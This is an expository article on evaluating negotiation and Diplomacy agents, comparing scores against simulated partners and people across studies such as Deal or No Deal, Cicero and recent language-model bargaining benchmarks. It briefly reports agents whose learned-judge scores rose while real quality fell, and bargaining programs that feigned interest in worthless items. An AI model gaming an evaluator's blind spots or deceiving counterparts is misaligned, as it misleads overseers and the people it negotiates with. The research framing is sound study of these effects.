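# Evaluating AI negotiation and Diplomacy agents against real counterparts

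## Why a negotiator's messages are hard to judge

In a negotiation, parties with different aims try to agree on a joint decision, such as a price or a division of goods. Since 2017, researchers have built agents that negotiate in ordinary language, some on behalf of a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. Early agents divided small piles of books, hats and balls with strangers online. Cicero, which a team at Meta entered in a league of the board game Diplomacy in 2022, negotiated alliances with six other players at a time. Newer agents run on general-purpose language models and haggle over prices.

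The effect of an offer or promise depends on how the counterpart, the human or machine on the other side, responds to it, and the agent cannot see the counterpart's aims and limits. This makes it hard to judge whether the agent bargains well.

### Private values and the terms of a deal

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, set up about the simplest bargaining problem that still needs conversation. Two players bargain over five to seven items. Each has a private list of what the items are worth, and the whole pile is worth 10 points to each player. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

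In one of the paper's dialogues, two players divided a book, a hat and three balls. The first player valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. The second valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The first player took the book and the hat for 10 points, and the second took the balls for 6. This deal was Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. If the first player had also kept a ball, the deal would not have been Pareto-optimal, because the ball was worth 2 points to the second player and none to the first. But a deal that gave the first player only the hat, for 4 points to the second player's 9, would also have been Pareto-optimal. Pareto optimality measures whether a deal wastes points, not which player got the better of the other.

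To judge how well an agent negotiates, an evaluator needs the outcome score, which is what the agent obtained in points, money or share of the board. Failed negotiations count at their real value, which here is zero. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

In a price negotiation, the crucial private fact is each party's reservation value, the worst deal it would accept before walking away. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *reservation price*, derives this value from the party's alternatives. The party lists what it could do if the talks failed, puts a value on each option, and uses the best one as the standard that any deal must beat. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, calls the distance between the two sides' limits the bargaining range. If the range is negative, the parties can't settle unless at least one of them changes its limit. A high agreement rate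 is therefore not good in itself, because a seller can reach a perfect rate by selling below cost and losing money.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy has seven players, each in charge of a European power on a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, which count for scoring, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn begins with private one-to-one conversations, in which players can discuss anything but nothing they say is binding. Then all seven submit their orders simultaneously. The game with these conversations is called full-press Diplomacy, and the game without them is called no-press Diplomacy. Two units with equal support that move to the same region usually block each other, so a player who wants to advance often has to persuade a neighbour to lend a unit's support. Few games end in outright victory. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by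 combining language models*, the paper that introduced Cicero, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues stopped play at the end of the game year 1908 and divided the points in proportion to the square of each player's supply centres, so ten centres earned four times as much as five.

### What a message is worth

Suppose a negotiator sends message m after a conversation h. Write P(r | m, h) for the probability that the counterpart gives reply r, and u(r) for what the negotiator can expect to end up with once that reply has come. The value of the message is

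V(m) = Σ P(r | m, h) × u(r),

where the sum runs over all possible replies r. If the reply settles the matter, u(r) is simply the gain from the deal, or from no deal. In longer talks it has to stand for everything that follows, including the negotiator's own later play. The awkward term is P. It describes the counterpart, and the reader of a transcript does not know it.

One program built by Lewis and colleagues chose its messages by estimating nearly this quantity. It drafted ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, averaged the points, and sent the candidate with the highest average. The continuations came from a model that imitated human dialogues, so the program used a guess at P.

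Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on the guess. A seller whose cost is 40 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand of 80 or 60. A sale at 80 brings a profit of 40, a sale at 60 brings 20, and a refusal brings nothing. If 70% of buyers would pay 80 and 95% would pay 60, the demands are worth

- 0.70 × 40 = 28 for the demand of 80,
- 0.95 × 20 = 19 for the demand of 60.

If only 30% of buyers are willing to pay 80 and nothing else changes, the value of the high demand drops to 0.30 × 40 = 12, while the low demand is still worth 19. The seller's messages are the same in both markets, but the low demand is now the better one. The high demand is better only when more than 47.5% of buyers are willing to pay 80. The transcript doesn't contain that percentage, so a reviewer can't tell from the messages alone which demand was better.

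Simpler statistics also fail to show the reversal. In both markets, average profit per completed sale is higher for the demand of 80 (40 against 20), and the agreement rate is higher for the demand of 60. Only the outcome score, which multiplies the two statistics, ranks the demands correctly in both markets. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of price negotiation for language models, defines an agent's objective the same way, as the chance of a deal times the average gain when there is one.

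### Three ways to assess an agent

The easiest way to evaluate a negotiator's messages is transcript rating, in which a person or a language model (called a judge model) reads the conversation and grades it. The grader sees every word and can catch many problems, such as an offer that breaks the rules or a message that contradicts the one before it. Cicero's developers had experts label messages from 126 game situations in this way. The experts could check whether a message fitted the board and the agent's own plan from the material in front of them. They also marked messages that seemed notably better than an average human's. That label is partly a forecast of how other players would react, and a grader can make it without ever learning whether the forecast was right.

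A second method is to run the agent against a simulated counterpart, a program or model that stands in for the real opponent. In self-play, the stand-in is a copy of the agent. The evaluator can observe many replies, thousands if necessary, and can replay a situation with a different message, which is impossible in real life. The evaluator can also know everything about the opponent. In TERMS-Bench, each simulated buyer or seller has a reservation value, a degree of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, all of which are visible to the evaluator but hidden from the agent. Every agent faces the same 1,800 episodes. The evaluator can then compute V(m), but the computation uses the simulator's P, so the result applies to people only to the extent that they reply as the simulator does.

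In live play, opponents pursue their own interests and can refuse, retaliate or adapt. Their replies show how the counterparts of interest respond, or at least how the ones who turned up do. The evaluator sees those replies and what the agent obtained, but usually doesn't learn the opponents' reservation values or how they would have answered messages the agent did not send. Live play is also slow. Cicero's 40 games took 72 hours of play over eight weeks.

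### The generator-verifier gap

The generator-verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing good work and judging whether work is good. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Many plans for supervising AI systems depend on such a gap, because a supervisor who can judge work they could not have produced can still train and correct a system more capable than themselves.

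In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues explicitly assumed that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. They proposed using people's judgements to train a reward model, a program that predicts how a person would score a result, and then training the agent to get high scores from it. Jan Leike gave a simpler example in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code, but if a second model points to a suspected bug, a person can confirm it with much less effort than it would have taken to find it.

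Mathematics contrasts most sharply with negotiation because a proof can be checked without observing anyone's reaction to it. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how Lean, software that checks each step of a proof, spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI had formulated its results fully in Lean when it announced its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026. A sceptic with the proof and a correct statement of the theorem can run the checker without knowing how OpenAI's system found the argument.

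Checking a bargaining move requires the opponent's reply. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) calls formal proofs "fully verifiable" because the problem statement fixes what counts as correct. It calls medical diagnosis only "ideally verifiable" because the right answer depends on information missing from the input, which more tests can supply. The seller's demand seems to be ideally verifiable too, since anyone who knew the buyer's limit could tell whether 80 was a mistake. But a patient wants the doctor to have the missing information, while a buyer has reason to keep it from the seller. Some of that information may not exist yet, if the buyer has not decided how to react to a steep demand.

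Asking an agent to explain its messages makes them a little easier to judge. Leike and colleagues suggest asking for explanations on yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare answer is no easier than giving one, because an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. In bargaining, a seller's agent might report that it asked for 80 because the buyer had mentioned a deadline, and a reviewer can check that the buyer did mention one. But the reviewer can't tell from the explanation whether buyers with deadlines pay 80, because that depends on how buyers behave.

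In other tasks, too, models are not always better at verifying than at generating. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how language models handle factual claims, found a robust gap only at certain levels of exposure to the facts in training, and it cites work on other tasks in which models generate better than they verify. Wei also lists exceptions to the rule that checking is easier than producing, including new diets. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people. A bargaining message is more like the diet than the sudoku, because it is easy to write but its merit depends on what happens to someone else afterwards.

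The practical danger for a supervisor is training an agent on judgements that ignore the counterpart's reply. Suppose a reviewer finds the demand of 80 greedy and prefers 60 everywhere. An agent trained on that reviewer's approval will learn to ask for 60, and in the first market it will lose 9 points per buyer while its ratings improve. Harder optimisation can make this kind of error worse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) demonstrated this with tiny computer programs, whose real quality could be measured by running them. Picking the best of 2,048 candidates by execution raised average quality from 0.08 to 0.83 on a scale of 0 to 1. When candidates were picked by a learned judge based only on surface features, the judge's scores kept rising, but real quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell back to 0.10. The judge was deliberately shallow and the programs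 were toys, so the numbers will not transfer to negotiation, but the same effect can occur whenever a judge has blind spots and an agent searches hard for approval.

### Counting the results

Negotiation is still easier to evaluate than most conversation because it ends in a result. Lewis and colleagues recommended it as a research task partly because "success is easy to measure", unlike in open-ended chat, where so many replies are reasonable that evaluation is notoriously difficult. Their players finished with points, and Diplomacy players finish with supply centres, so both can be scored without judging how well they write. Zhang and colleagues stress that negotiation has no built-in verifier of the sort that mathematics has, but they still call it "semi-verifiable" because the final terms are objective, even though the reasoning and language that led to them are not.

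Results measure a negotiator's quality more objectively than taste does, so an evaluator who can count them should. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train AI on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it ranks solutions by degree. A final score in points does well on the first and last of these, but against live opponents it is slow to obtain and noisy. Even in the first market above, the better demand leaves the seller with nothing three times in ten. A seller would have to try each demand on about 18 buyers before the expected difference in profit was twice its standard error, even though each trial involves only a single message with two possible replies. Simulated counterparts make checks fast and let many run at once, which partly explains their popularity, but the resulting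 scores may track real quality less closely.

A total score also doesn't show which messages earned it. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and Leike and colleagues give the example of working out which moves in a Go match led to the win. The problem can be severe in negotiation. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, but each game produced only one score, which depended on its moves on the board as well as its messages. An agent with strong enough tactics could score well even if its messages didn't help.

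## Simulated partners and self-play: scores that did not carry over to people

A negotiating program that practises against a simulated partner and is then scored against the same partner may score well only because it has learned that partner's habits. The 2017 *Deal or No Deal?* experiment illustrates this well, because Lewis and colleagues tested the same four programs against a simulated partner and against people.

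### Four bargaining programs

The researchers first collected examples of people bargaining. Pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, held 5,808 dialogues about dividing books, hats and balls. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximal score. After each dialogue, both players separately entered the deal they thought they had made, and if the entries conflicted, both scored zero. After ten turns they could also end without a deal, which scored zero too. The pairs agreed in 80.1% of dialogues and averaged 6.0 points per player.

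The imitation program was a neural network that learned to predict these dialogues word by word from one player's side, given that player's private values. It negotiated by producing the words a person would probably say next. It wrote fluently but compromised too readily. There are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so acceptance was often the most likely reply even when a counter-offer would have earned more.

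The RL program (for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward) started as a copy of the imitation program and then practised on a second copy, which the researchers kept frozen. After each of 4,086 simulated conversations, training made the program's words more likely if its score had beaten its running average, and less likely if it had fallen short. A word at position t in a dialogue of length T received credit in proportion to

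γ^(T−t) × (r − μ),

where r is the final score, μ the running average and γ = 0.95. A word 50 places before the end therefore got about 8% as much credit as the last word. This is a crude answer to the credit assignment problem, since every word in a successful negotiation gets some credit whether or not it helped. The researchers froze the partner because the language drifted away from human English when both sides learned. They also mixed in one round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement.

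The rollouts program used the imitation network and planned each message with the simulated continuations described earlier. RL+rollouts used the same planning with the reinforced network.

All four then negotiated over items and values that were not in their training data. The simulated partner was the imitation program. The human partners were again Mechanical Turk workers, who believed they were talking to other people, and few seemed to notice that they weren't.

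| Program | Opponent | Score, all dialogues (program – opponent) | Score, agreed deals only | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Simulated | 5.4 – 5.5 | 6.2 – 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| RL | Simulated | 7.1 – 4.2 | 7.9 – 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Rollouts | Simulated | 7.3 – 5.1 | 7.9 – 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| RL+rollouts | Simulated | 8.3 – 4.2 | 8.8 – 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |
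| Imitation | People | 4.7 – 5.8 | 6.2 – 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| RL | People | 4.3 – 5.0 | 6.4 – 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | People | 5.2 – 5.4 | 7.1 – 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| RL+rollouts | People | 4.6 – 4.2 | 8.0 – 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

### Splitting the score

Against the simulated partner, RL+rollouts looked like a triumph, with 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people it scored 4.6, slightly less than plain imitation. As in the earlier example of the seller, the overall score is the agreement rate times the average score in agreed deals:

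- RL+rollouts: 0.572 × 8.0 = 4.6
- Imitation: 0.765 × 6.2 = 4.7

RL+rollouts ranks first of the four and imitation last if only agreed deals are counted. Over all dialogues, imitation ranks second and RL+rollouts third. The difference of 0.1 may be noise, since the paper gives no error margins for these scores. RL+rollouts scored 1.8 points more per deal than imitation, but that clearly didn't make up for the deals it failed to reach. To match the 5.2 points of the rollouts program, it would have needed to reach a deal with people in 65% of dialogues.

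If people had agreed as often as the simulated partner did, RL+rollouts would have scored 0.944 × 8.0 = 7.6 against them. Worse terms therefore account for less than one of the 3.7 points it lost between simulation and reality, and failure to reach a deal accounts for the other three.

Two other columns make RL+rollouts look better than it was. It was the only program to outscore its human partners, but it did so by lowering their scores. People earned 5.8 points against the imitation program and 4.2 against RL+rollouts, while the programs earned about the same. A principal who wants points gains nothing when the other side scores less. RL+rollouts also had the highest share of Pareto-optimal deals, but this statistic leaves out the 43% of negotiations in which both sides ended with nothing.

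### Why people walked away

RL+rollouts bargained harder. Its dialogues with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation program, and it tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who often preferred getting no points to giving in to a stubborn opponent. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated partner, which did not capture this preference. In the notation of the previous section, the program's estimate of P put too little probability on a refusal to deal.

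Planning can make such an error worse, just as searching hard for a flawed judge's approval can. RL+rollouts had a habit of opening with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. The researchers suggest that in the human dialogues messages with this opening usually came at the end, and partners rarely bargained further after them. A model of those dialogues would therefore predict that the counter-offer would go through. Real partners found the habit frustrating. (The goal-driven programs also feigned interest in worthless items, a tactic that a later section takes up.)

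Simulation did correctly predict that rollouts alone would beat imitation, but it predicted a gain of 1.9 points, and the gain with people was 0.5. It also predicted that RL alone would beat imitation by 1.7 points, but with people RL alone scored 0.4 points lower than imitation.

One obvious fix is to fit the simulated opponent to the real one. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that meet the same opponent repeatedly. Before each message, the agent drafts several strategies and simulates how the negotiation would continue after each. The simulated opponent is a language model given the transcripts of earlier rounds with the real opponent. In tests with language models on both sides, the agent's results improved over repeated rounds.

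Liu and colleagues also proved that no single policy is best against every opponent in their two bargaining games. For any policy, there is an opponent against whom it earns at most 1/M of what the best reply would earn, where M is the number of possible messages. For example, an opponent might give way only on hearing one particular sentence. That opponent is contrived, but the researchers found a milder version of the problem when they gave a model seven different instructions, such as to be cunning or to value fairness. None of the seven did best against all the others.

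Some methods use a simulated opponent that leans towards replies favouring the agent when its prediction of the real opponent's reply is uncertain. This encourages the agent to explore. Refusals can correct the optimism over many rounds, but they come too late in a one-off negotiation, which is what the 2017 programs faced.

### Self-play without human examples

The 2017 programs at least practised on an imitation of people, whereas pure self-play uses no human examples. It still works very well in some games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy only by playing against itself. DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version, France against Austria. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which players consider the much harder side.

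The researchers then trained DORA on the full seven-player game without messages and tested it among agents that had learned from human games. One was DipNet, a network from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained on more than 150,000 human games. Another, SearchBot, adds a one-turn look-ahead to networks of this kind. HumanDNVI-NPU began with human games and improved through self-play, but during training it drew its candidate moves from a fixed model that imitated human play. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents would score one seventh, or 14.3%.

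| Other agent | One DORA among six of them | One of them among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA, second training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

Six DORAs together easily beat any lone outsider, but a lone DORA scores below par among every other agent except DipNet. Among DipNets it scored 22.8%, well short of SearchBot's 49.4% in the same seat. The bottom row shows a second DORA, trained by the same method with a different random seed, and each DORA did badly among copies of the other. Each run had probably settled into its own conventions, which outsiders did not share, since weak tactics can't explain this result.

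### Why the guarantee needs two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(x, y) be my expected payoff when I play strategy x and my opponent plays y. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

The equation means that I have a strategy that earns me at least this common value, v, on average against any opponent, including one who plays unlike anyone I trained against. Suitable self-play algorithms converge to such a strategy, which is why they can become superhuman at chess or two-player poker without any information about how people play.

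With seven players the guarantee disappears, even though Diplomacy is still zero-sum overall. Two players can now gain together at the expense of a third. A Nash equilibrium ensures only that no player can do better by changing strategy while the other six keep theirs, and there may be many equilibria.

Suppose two allies, North and South, can capture a region if one moves in and the other supports exactly that move. If both try to move in, or both offer support, the attack fails. "North attacks, South supports" and the reverse are both equilibria. A program that trains with copies of itself will settle on one of these and get a perfect score in every self-play test, but it will fail with an ally who expects the other arrangement, however long it has trained.

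Self-play has still done well in six-player poker, where players have little opportunity to cooperate. It is far less suited to conversation. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that agents that develop a free-form language through self-play alone would almost certainly not arrive at English.

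### Staying close to human play

The 2022 paper's remedy was to make departures from human play costly. During planning, each player maximises

u(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the player's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its moves, and u(π) is its expected score. The anchor τ is a network trained to imitate human moves. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π shifts towards moves that people rarely make. A larger λ penalises deviation from τ more heavily. The policy that best balances expected score against this penalty gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected score from move a.

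For example, suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. With λ = 0.1, the formula raises the probability of B from 10% to 23%. With λ = 0.01, the player chooses B almost every time.

Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some that stay close to human habit and some that depart from it to play better. It uses a very low λ for its own moves, so it responds almost as well as it can to the roughly human behaviour it expects from others. The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, through self-play under these rules.

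For comparison, they trained BRBot, which learned the best response to six players who all follow the imitation network. The 2017 RL program learned from its frozen partner in essentially the same way.

All three entered a tournament along with DORA. Sixty-two people took part in 200 games, each with six people and one agent. The players knew an agent was present but not which player it was, and they received hourly pay so that they had less reason to collude. The researchers also scored the agents among a varied population of other programs, most of them based on imitating human moves.

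| Agent | Score among programs | Score among people | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors on the scores among people are 3 to 4 percentage points. DORA's deficit is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the tournament alone can't establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best humans, as the researchers acknowledge. BRBot did fairly well, so training against a fixed imitation of people doesn't always fail as it did in 2017. The researchers think BRBot's weakness was overfitting to the imitation network, which blunders more often than people do.

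Three expert players reviewed a sample of the games without knowing which agent was which. They said DORA picked fights with too many neighbours at once and didn't expect them to turn against it. In one game it attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally. One expert wrote that it didn't seem to account for "vindictiveness". The 2017 bargaining programs had similarly failed to account for workers who would take zero points rather than yield, much as a Diplomacy player may accept a loss to punish an aggressor.

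The scores among programs predicted the human results quite well here. One reason may be that the population of programs was varied, so an agent couldn't score well by exploiting one partner's quirks. Diplodocus's lead over BRBot was larger in that population, though, at 10 or 11 points compared with 3 or 4 among people. Several of the programs used the same planning method as Diplodocus, which may have widened its lead.

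### Language models in place of people

Evaluators now often instruct a general-purpose language model to play a buyer, customer or rival in place of a person. Such a model has learned from far more human writing than the 2017 network, so it might behave more like a person. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether it does.

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) measured how often negotiators walk away, the behavior that caused RL+rollouts to fail. Its human data came from 248 role-played disputes over a basketball jersey, in which buyer and seller argued about a refund, hostile reviews and apologies. The researchers then had four language models act out the same dispute, each against a copy of itself, about 250 times per model, with assigned personalities matched to those of the human participants. People walked away from 13%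 of the disputes. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 18%, GPT-4.1 in 22% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 53%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet practically never did.

An aggressive agent tested on a partner that never leaves would probably get an inflated score, as RL+rollouts did in simulation. With a partner that leaves half the time, even a reasonable agent could look reckless. Each model here faced only itself, so the exact rates would change with a different opponent, but they vary enough between models that the choice of simulated partner could decide the result.

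Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, found that a stand-in's agreement rate can depend even more on its set-up. In his simulations, an authority and four interest groups negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns, and the authority decided whatever remained unresolved. Across four model families, with and without their built-in reasoning modes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. When the models kept short private notes on concessions and open issues, they usually reached agreement. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went from 0 agreements in 45 runs to 43 in 45.

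Andric compared the models with published human results rather than having people play the same scenarios. One such result was full consensus in about a third of American negotiated rulemakings, the procedure his scenarios imitate. Simple hand-coded negotiators agreed in most runs under the same rules, which Andric offers as evidence against the explanation that holding out was simply rational because the authority would settle everything without penalty. He doesn't present the note-taking models as realistic either, because near-universal compromise is as implausible as near-universal failure.

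The failures were also hard to spot by reading the dialogues. In a scenario about rationing electricity in an emergency, the model DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning switched on made varied moves and softened its position in 93% of runs. No two runs followed the same path, yet all 15 ended without a deal.

Similar totals can also hide different behaviour. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which a later section describes, some models looked like substitutes for people based on their totals but traded differently. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) had language models negotiate in situations from 1,000 phases of human games, and their mix of tactics differed substantially from the human players'.

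The largest direct comparisons come from customer service, where a customer and an agent mostly want the same thing but company policy limits what the agent can do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the service agent. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers supplied more information up front and complained less. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Instructing a simulator to act more like the people in the study improved some features but made it match them less well overall.

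Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulated scores were also too low on some tasks and too high on others. The agent succeeded with 31% of American participants on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but with only 39% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably statistical, because tasks chosen for five straight failures tend to look easier when retested. That can't explain most of the drop on the moderate tasks.

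The match was also closer for American speakers of standard English than for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with average errors of 11.7 and 20.3 percentage points, respectively.

### When stand-ins do predict people

Some stand-ins came close to human behavior. In the jersey dispute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used threats, appeals to rules, proposals and other strategies in nearly human proportions. The average gap between the two sides' scores was 34.5 points in its deals and 33.9 in human ones. But it never walked away, and its anger was further from human levels than any other model's. A stand-in can therefore be good enough for studying the terms of deals but still mislead researchers about whether people would reach one.

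*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more general success, in maths tutoring and document writing. Its researchers collected 909 conversations between people and AI assistants, and gave simulated users profiles describing a person's background and writing style. The best simulators' ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is useful for comparing assistants, but a tutor and student share a goal, so the student has no reason to hide a reservation value or punish greed, as a negotiating partner might.

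Another option is to train the simulator on human conversations, as *MIMESIS* (2026) did, adding 13 patterns of realistic user behaviour. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across nine user models that neither group had encountered. Those nine were also simulators, so the result shows that the skills carry over between simulators, but people may still respond differently.

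Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. Researchers can also combine the two kinds of data statistically. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a paper on methods for negotiation research, describes a design based on prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. In its simplest form,

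corrected estimate = simulated average + average of (human result − simulated result) on the shared scenarios.

Suppose an agent reaches a deal in 94% of several thousand simulated negotiations. The evaluator repeats 200 randomly chosen scenarios with people, who agree 37 percentage points less often than the simulated partner did in those scenarios. The corrected agreement rate is 57%. This estimate is more precise than one based on the 200 human results alone only if the simulated results help predict which scenarios people will reject. The correction also applies only to the agent that the evaluator tested. In the 2017 experiment, the simulated partner overstated the imitation program's agreement rate by 11 points and that of RL+rollouts by 37, so applying the first program's correction to the second would still have overestimated its agreement rate by 26 points.

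## Language-model benchmarks that use scripted or model opponents

A general-purpose language model can bargain without special training, so testing one requires only an opponent and a way to keep score. Human opponents are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use software instead. Some use opponents that follow rules written by the researchers, while others have language models bargain with one another. Failures against a scripted opponent are easier to explain because the evaluator knows its rules. A language-model opponent is closer to what an agent may meet in a real market, but nobody can fully explain why it accepted or refused an offer.

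### Scripted counterparts

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language models through the 1,800 episodes of TERMS-Bench, in which the model bargains with a program over a single price. In some episodes the two sides' limits overlap, so a deal can benefit both. Others test whether the model adapts to time pressure. In a third group no price suits both sides, so the right result is no deal.

At each turn the program draws a decision and a price from probabilities that depend on its private type and the conversation so far. It also draws a mood and a posture, which shape the wording of its message but never alter its decision or price. The six families of counterpart differ mainly in how strongly the program reacts to the agent's latest move and whether its wording reveals its stance. The Candid, Taciturn, Expressive and Strategic families cover the four combinations of these traits. The Stochastic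 family adds noise to the prices, and the Adversarial family bargains aggressively. The agent doesn't know which family it faces. If its results fall when the wording becomes uninformative, it was probably relying on the wording. Noise is the more likely problem if its results fall only against the Stochastic family.

The main score is the average share of the bargaining range that the agent captured, with failed negotiations counted as zero. The benchmark also reports the agreement rate and the average share in agreed deals. Three further measures cover

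- how often the agent makes a deal when no deal could suit both sides,
- how far its guesses about the counterpart's reservation value, urgency and stance are from the truth,
- how often it breaks a serious rule, such as accepting a price beyond its own limit.

The leading models closed nearly all the deals worth closing, so a ranking by agreement rate would not have shown how they differed. The differences were in how much of the bargaining range they captured, how well they read the counterpart and how reliably they followed the rules.

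Because the researchers wrote the counterpart, they can also work out where an agent's losses come from. They run the same episodes with different amounts of information. First the agent bargains normally. Then it receives the correct probabilities for the counterpart's private facts, given the evidence so far. Finally it receives the facts themselves. The researchers also compute a reference policy, which does as well as possible against this particular program. The gap between the reference and the agent's normal result is then the sum of three parts:

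- result with correct probabilities − normal result (poor inference),
- result with the facts − result with correct probabilities (uncertainty that good inference could not remove),
- reference result − result with the facts (poor use of the information).

Suppose the reference policy earns 70 points and an agent normally earns 40, but the agent earns 45 when given the correct probabilities and 50 when given the facts. The agent then loses 5 points to poor inference, 5 to uncertainty and 20 to poor bargaining. Training it to guess its counterpart's limits better would help its principal only slightly.

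Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that telling agents what the other side valued did not reliably improve their deals in negotiations over several attributes at once. The agents' reasoning reflected this information early and accurately, but they often offered what the counterpart wanted without asking for something valuable in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. When the researchers required agents to state what they wanted in exchange before each concession, individual turns looked more strategic. Grading the transcripts turn by turn would therefore have suggested progress, but the final agreements were no more efficient when measured against the known values.

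Zhang and colleagues stress that the reference policy in TERMS-Bench is optimal only against the benchmark's own simulator. A person might turn down a good price because of an insult several messages earlier, but a scripted counterpart will do so only if its designers included that behavior.

### Models against models

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), a group centred at Yale, had five language models bargain with one another over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of these 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A deal could benefit both sides in only 400 of the 600 listings. The models made formal offers through commands separate from their messages, so software could score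 every deal without interpreting the conversation.

The scores below cover the 400 listings where a deal made sense. Each score is the agreement rate multiplied by the average share of the bargaining range.

| Model | Score as buyer | Score as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

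Sellers had an advantage, probably because they posted the first price. The top two models had the same ranks in both roles, but DeepSeek-V3 was third as a buyer and last as a seller.

As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller. It got the best terms and also the highest agreement rate, despite its high opening price. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet its agreement rate of 86.4% was the lowest of the five buyers. Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's method as price discrimination, in which a seller starts high and comes down until each buyer gives in, so that weaker buyers pay more. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the range from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% from a copy of itself. The explanation fits the data, but the study did not vary opening offers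 experimentally, and the five models differ in many other ways.

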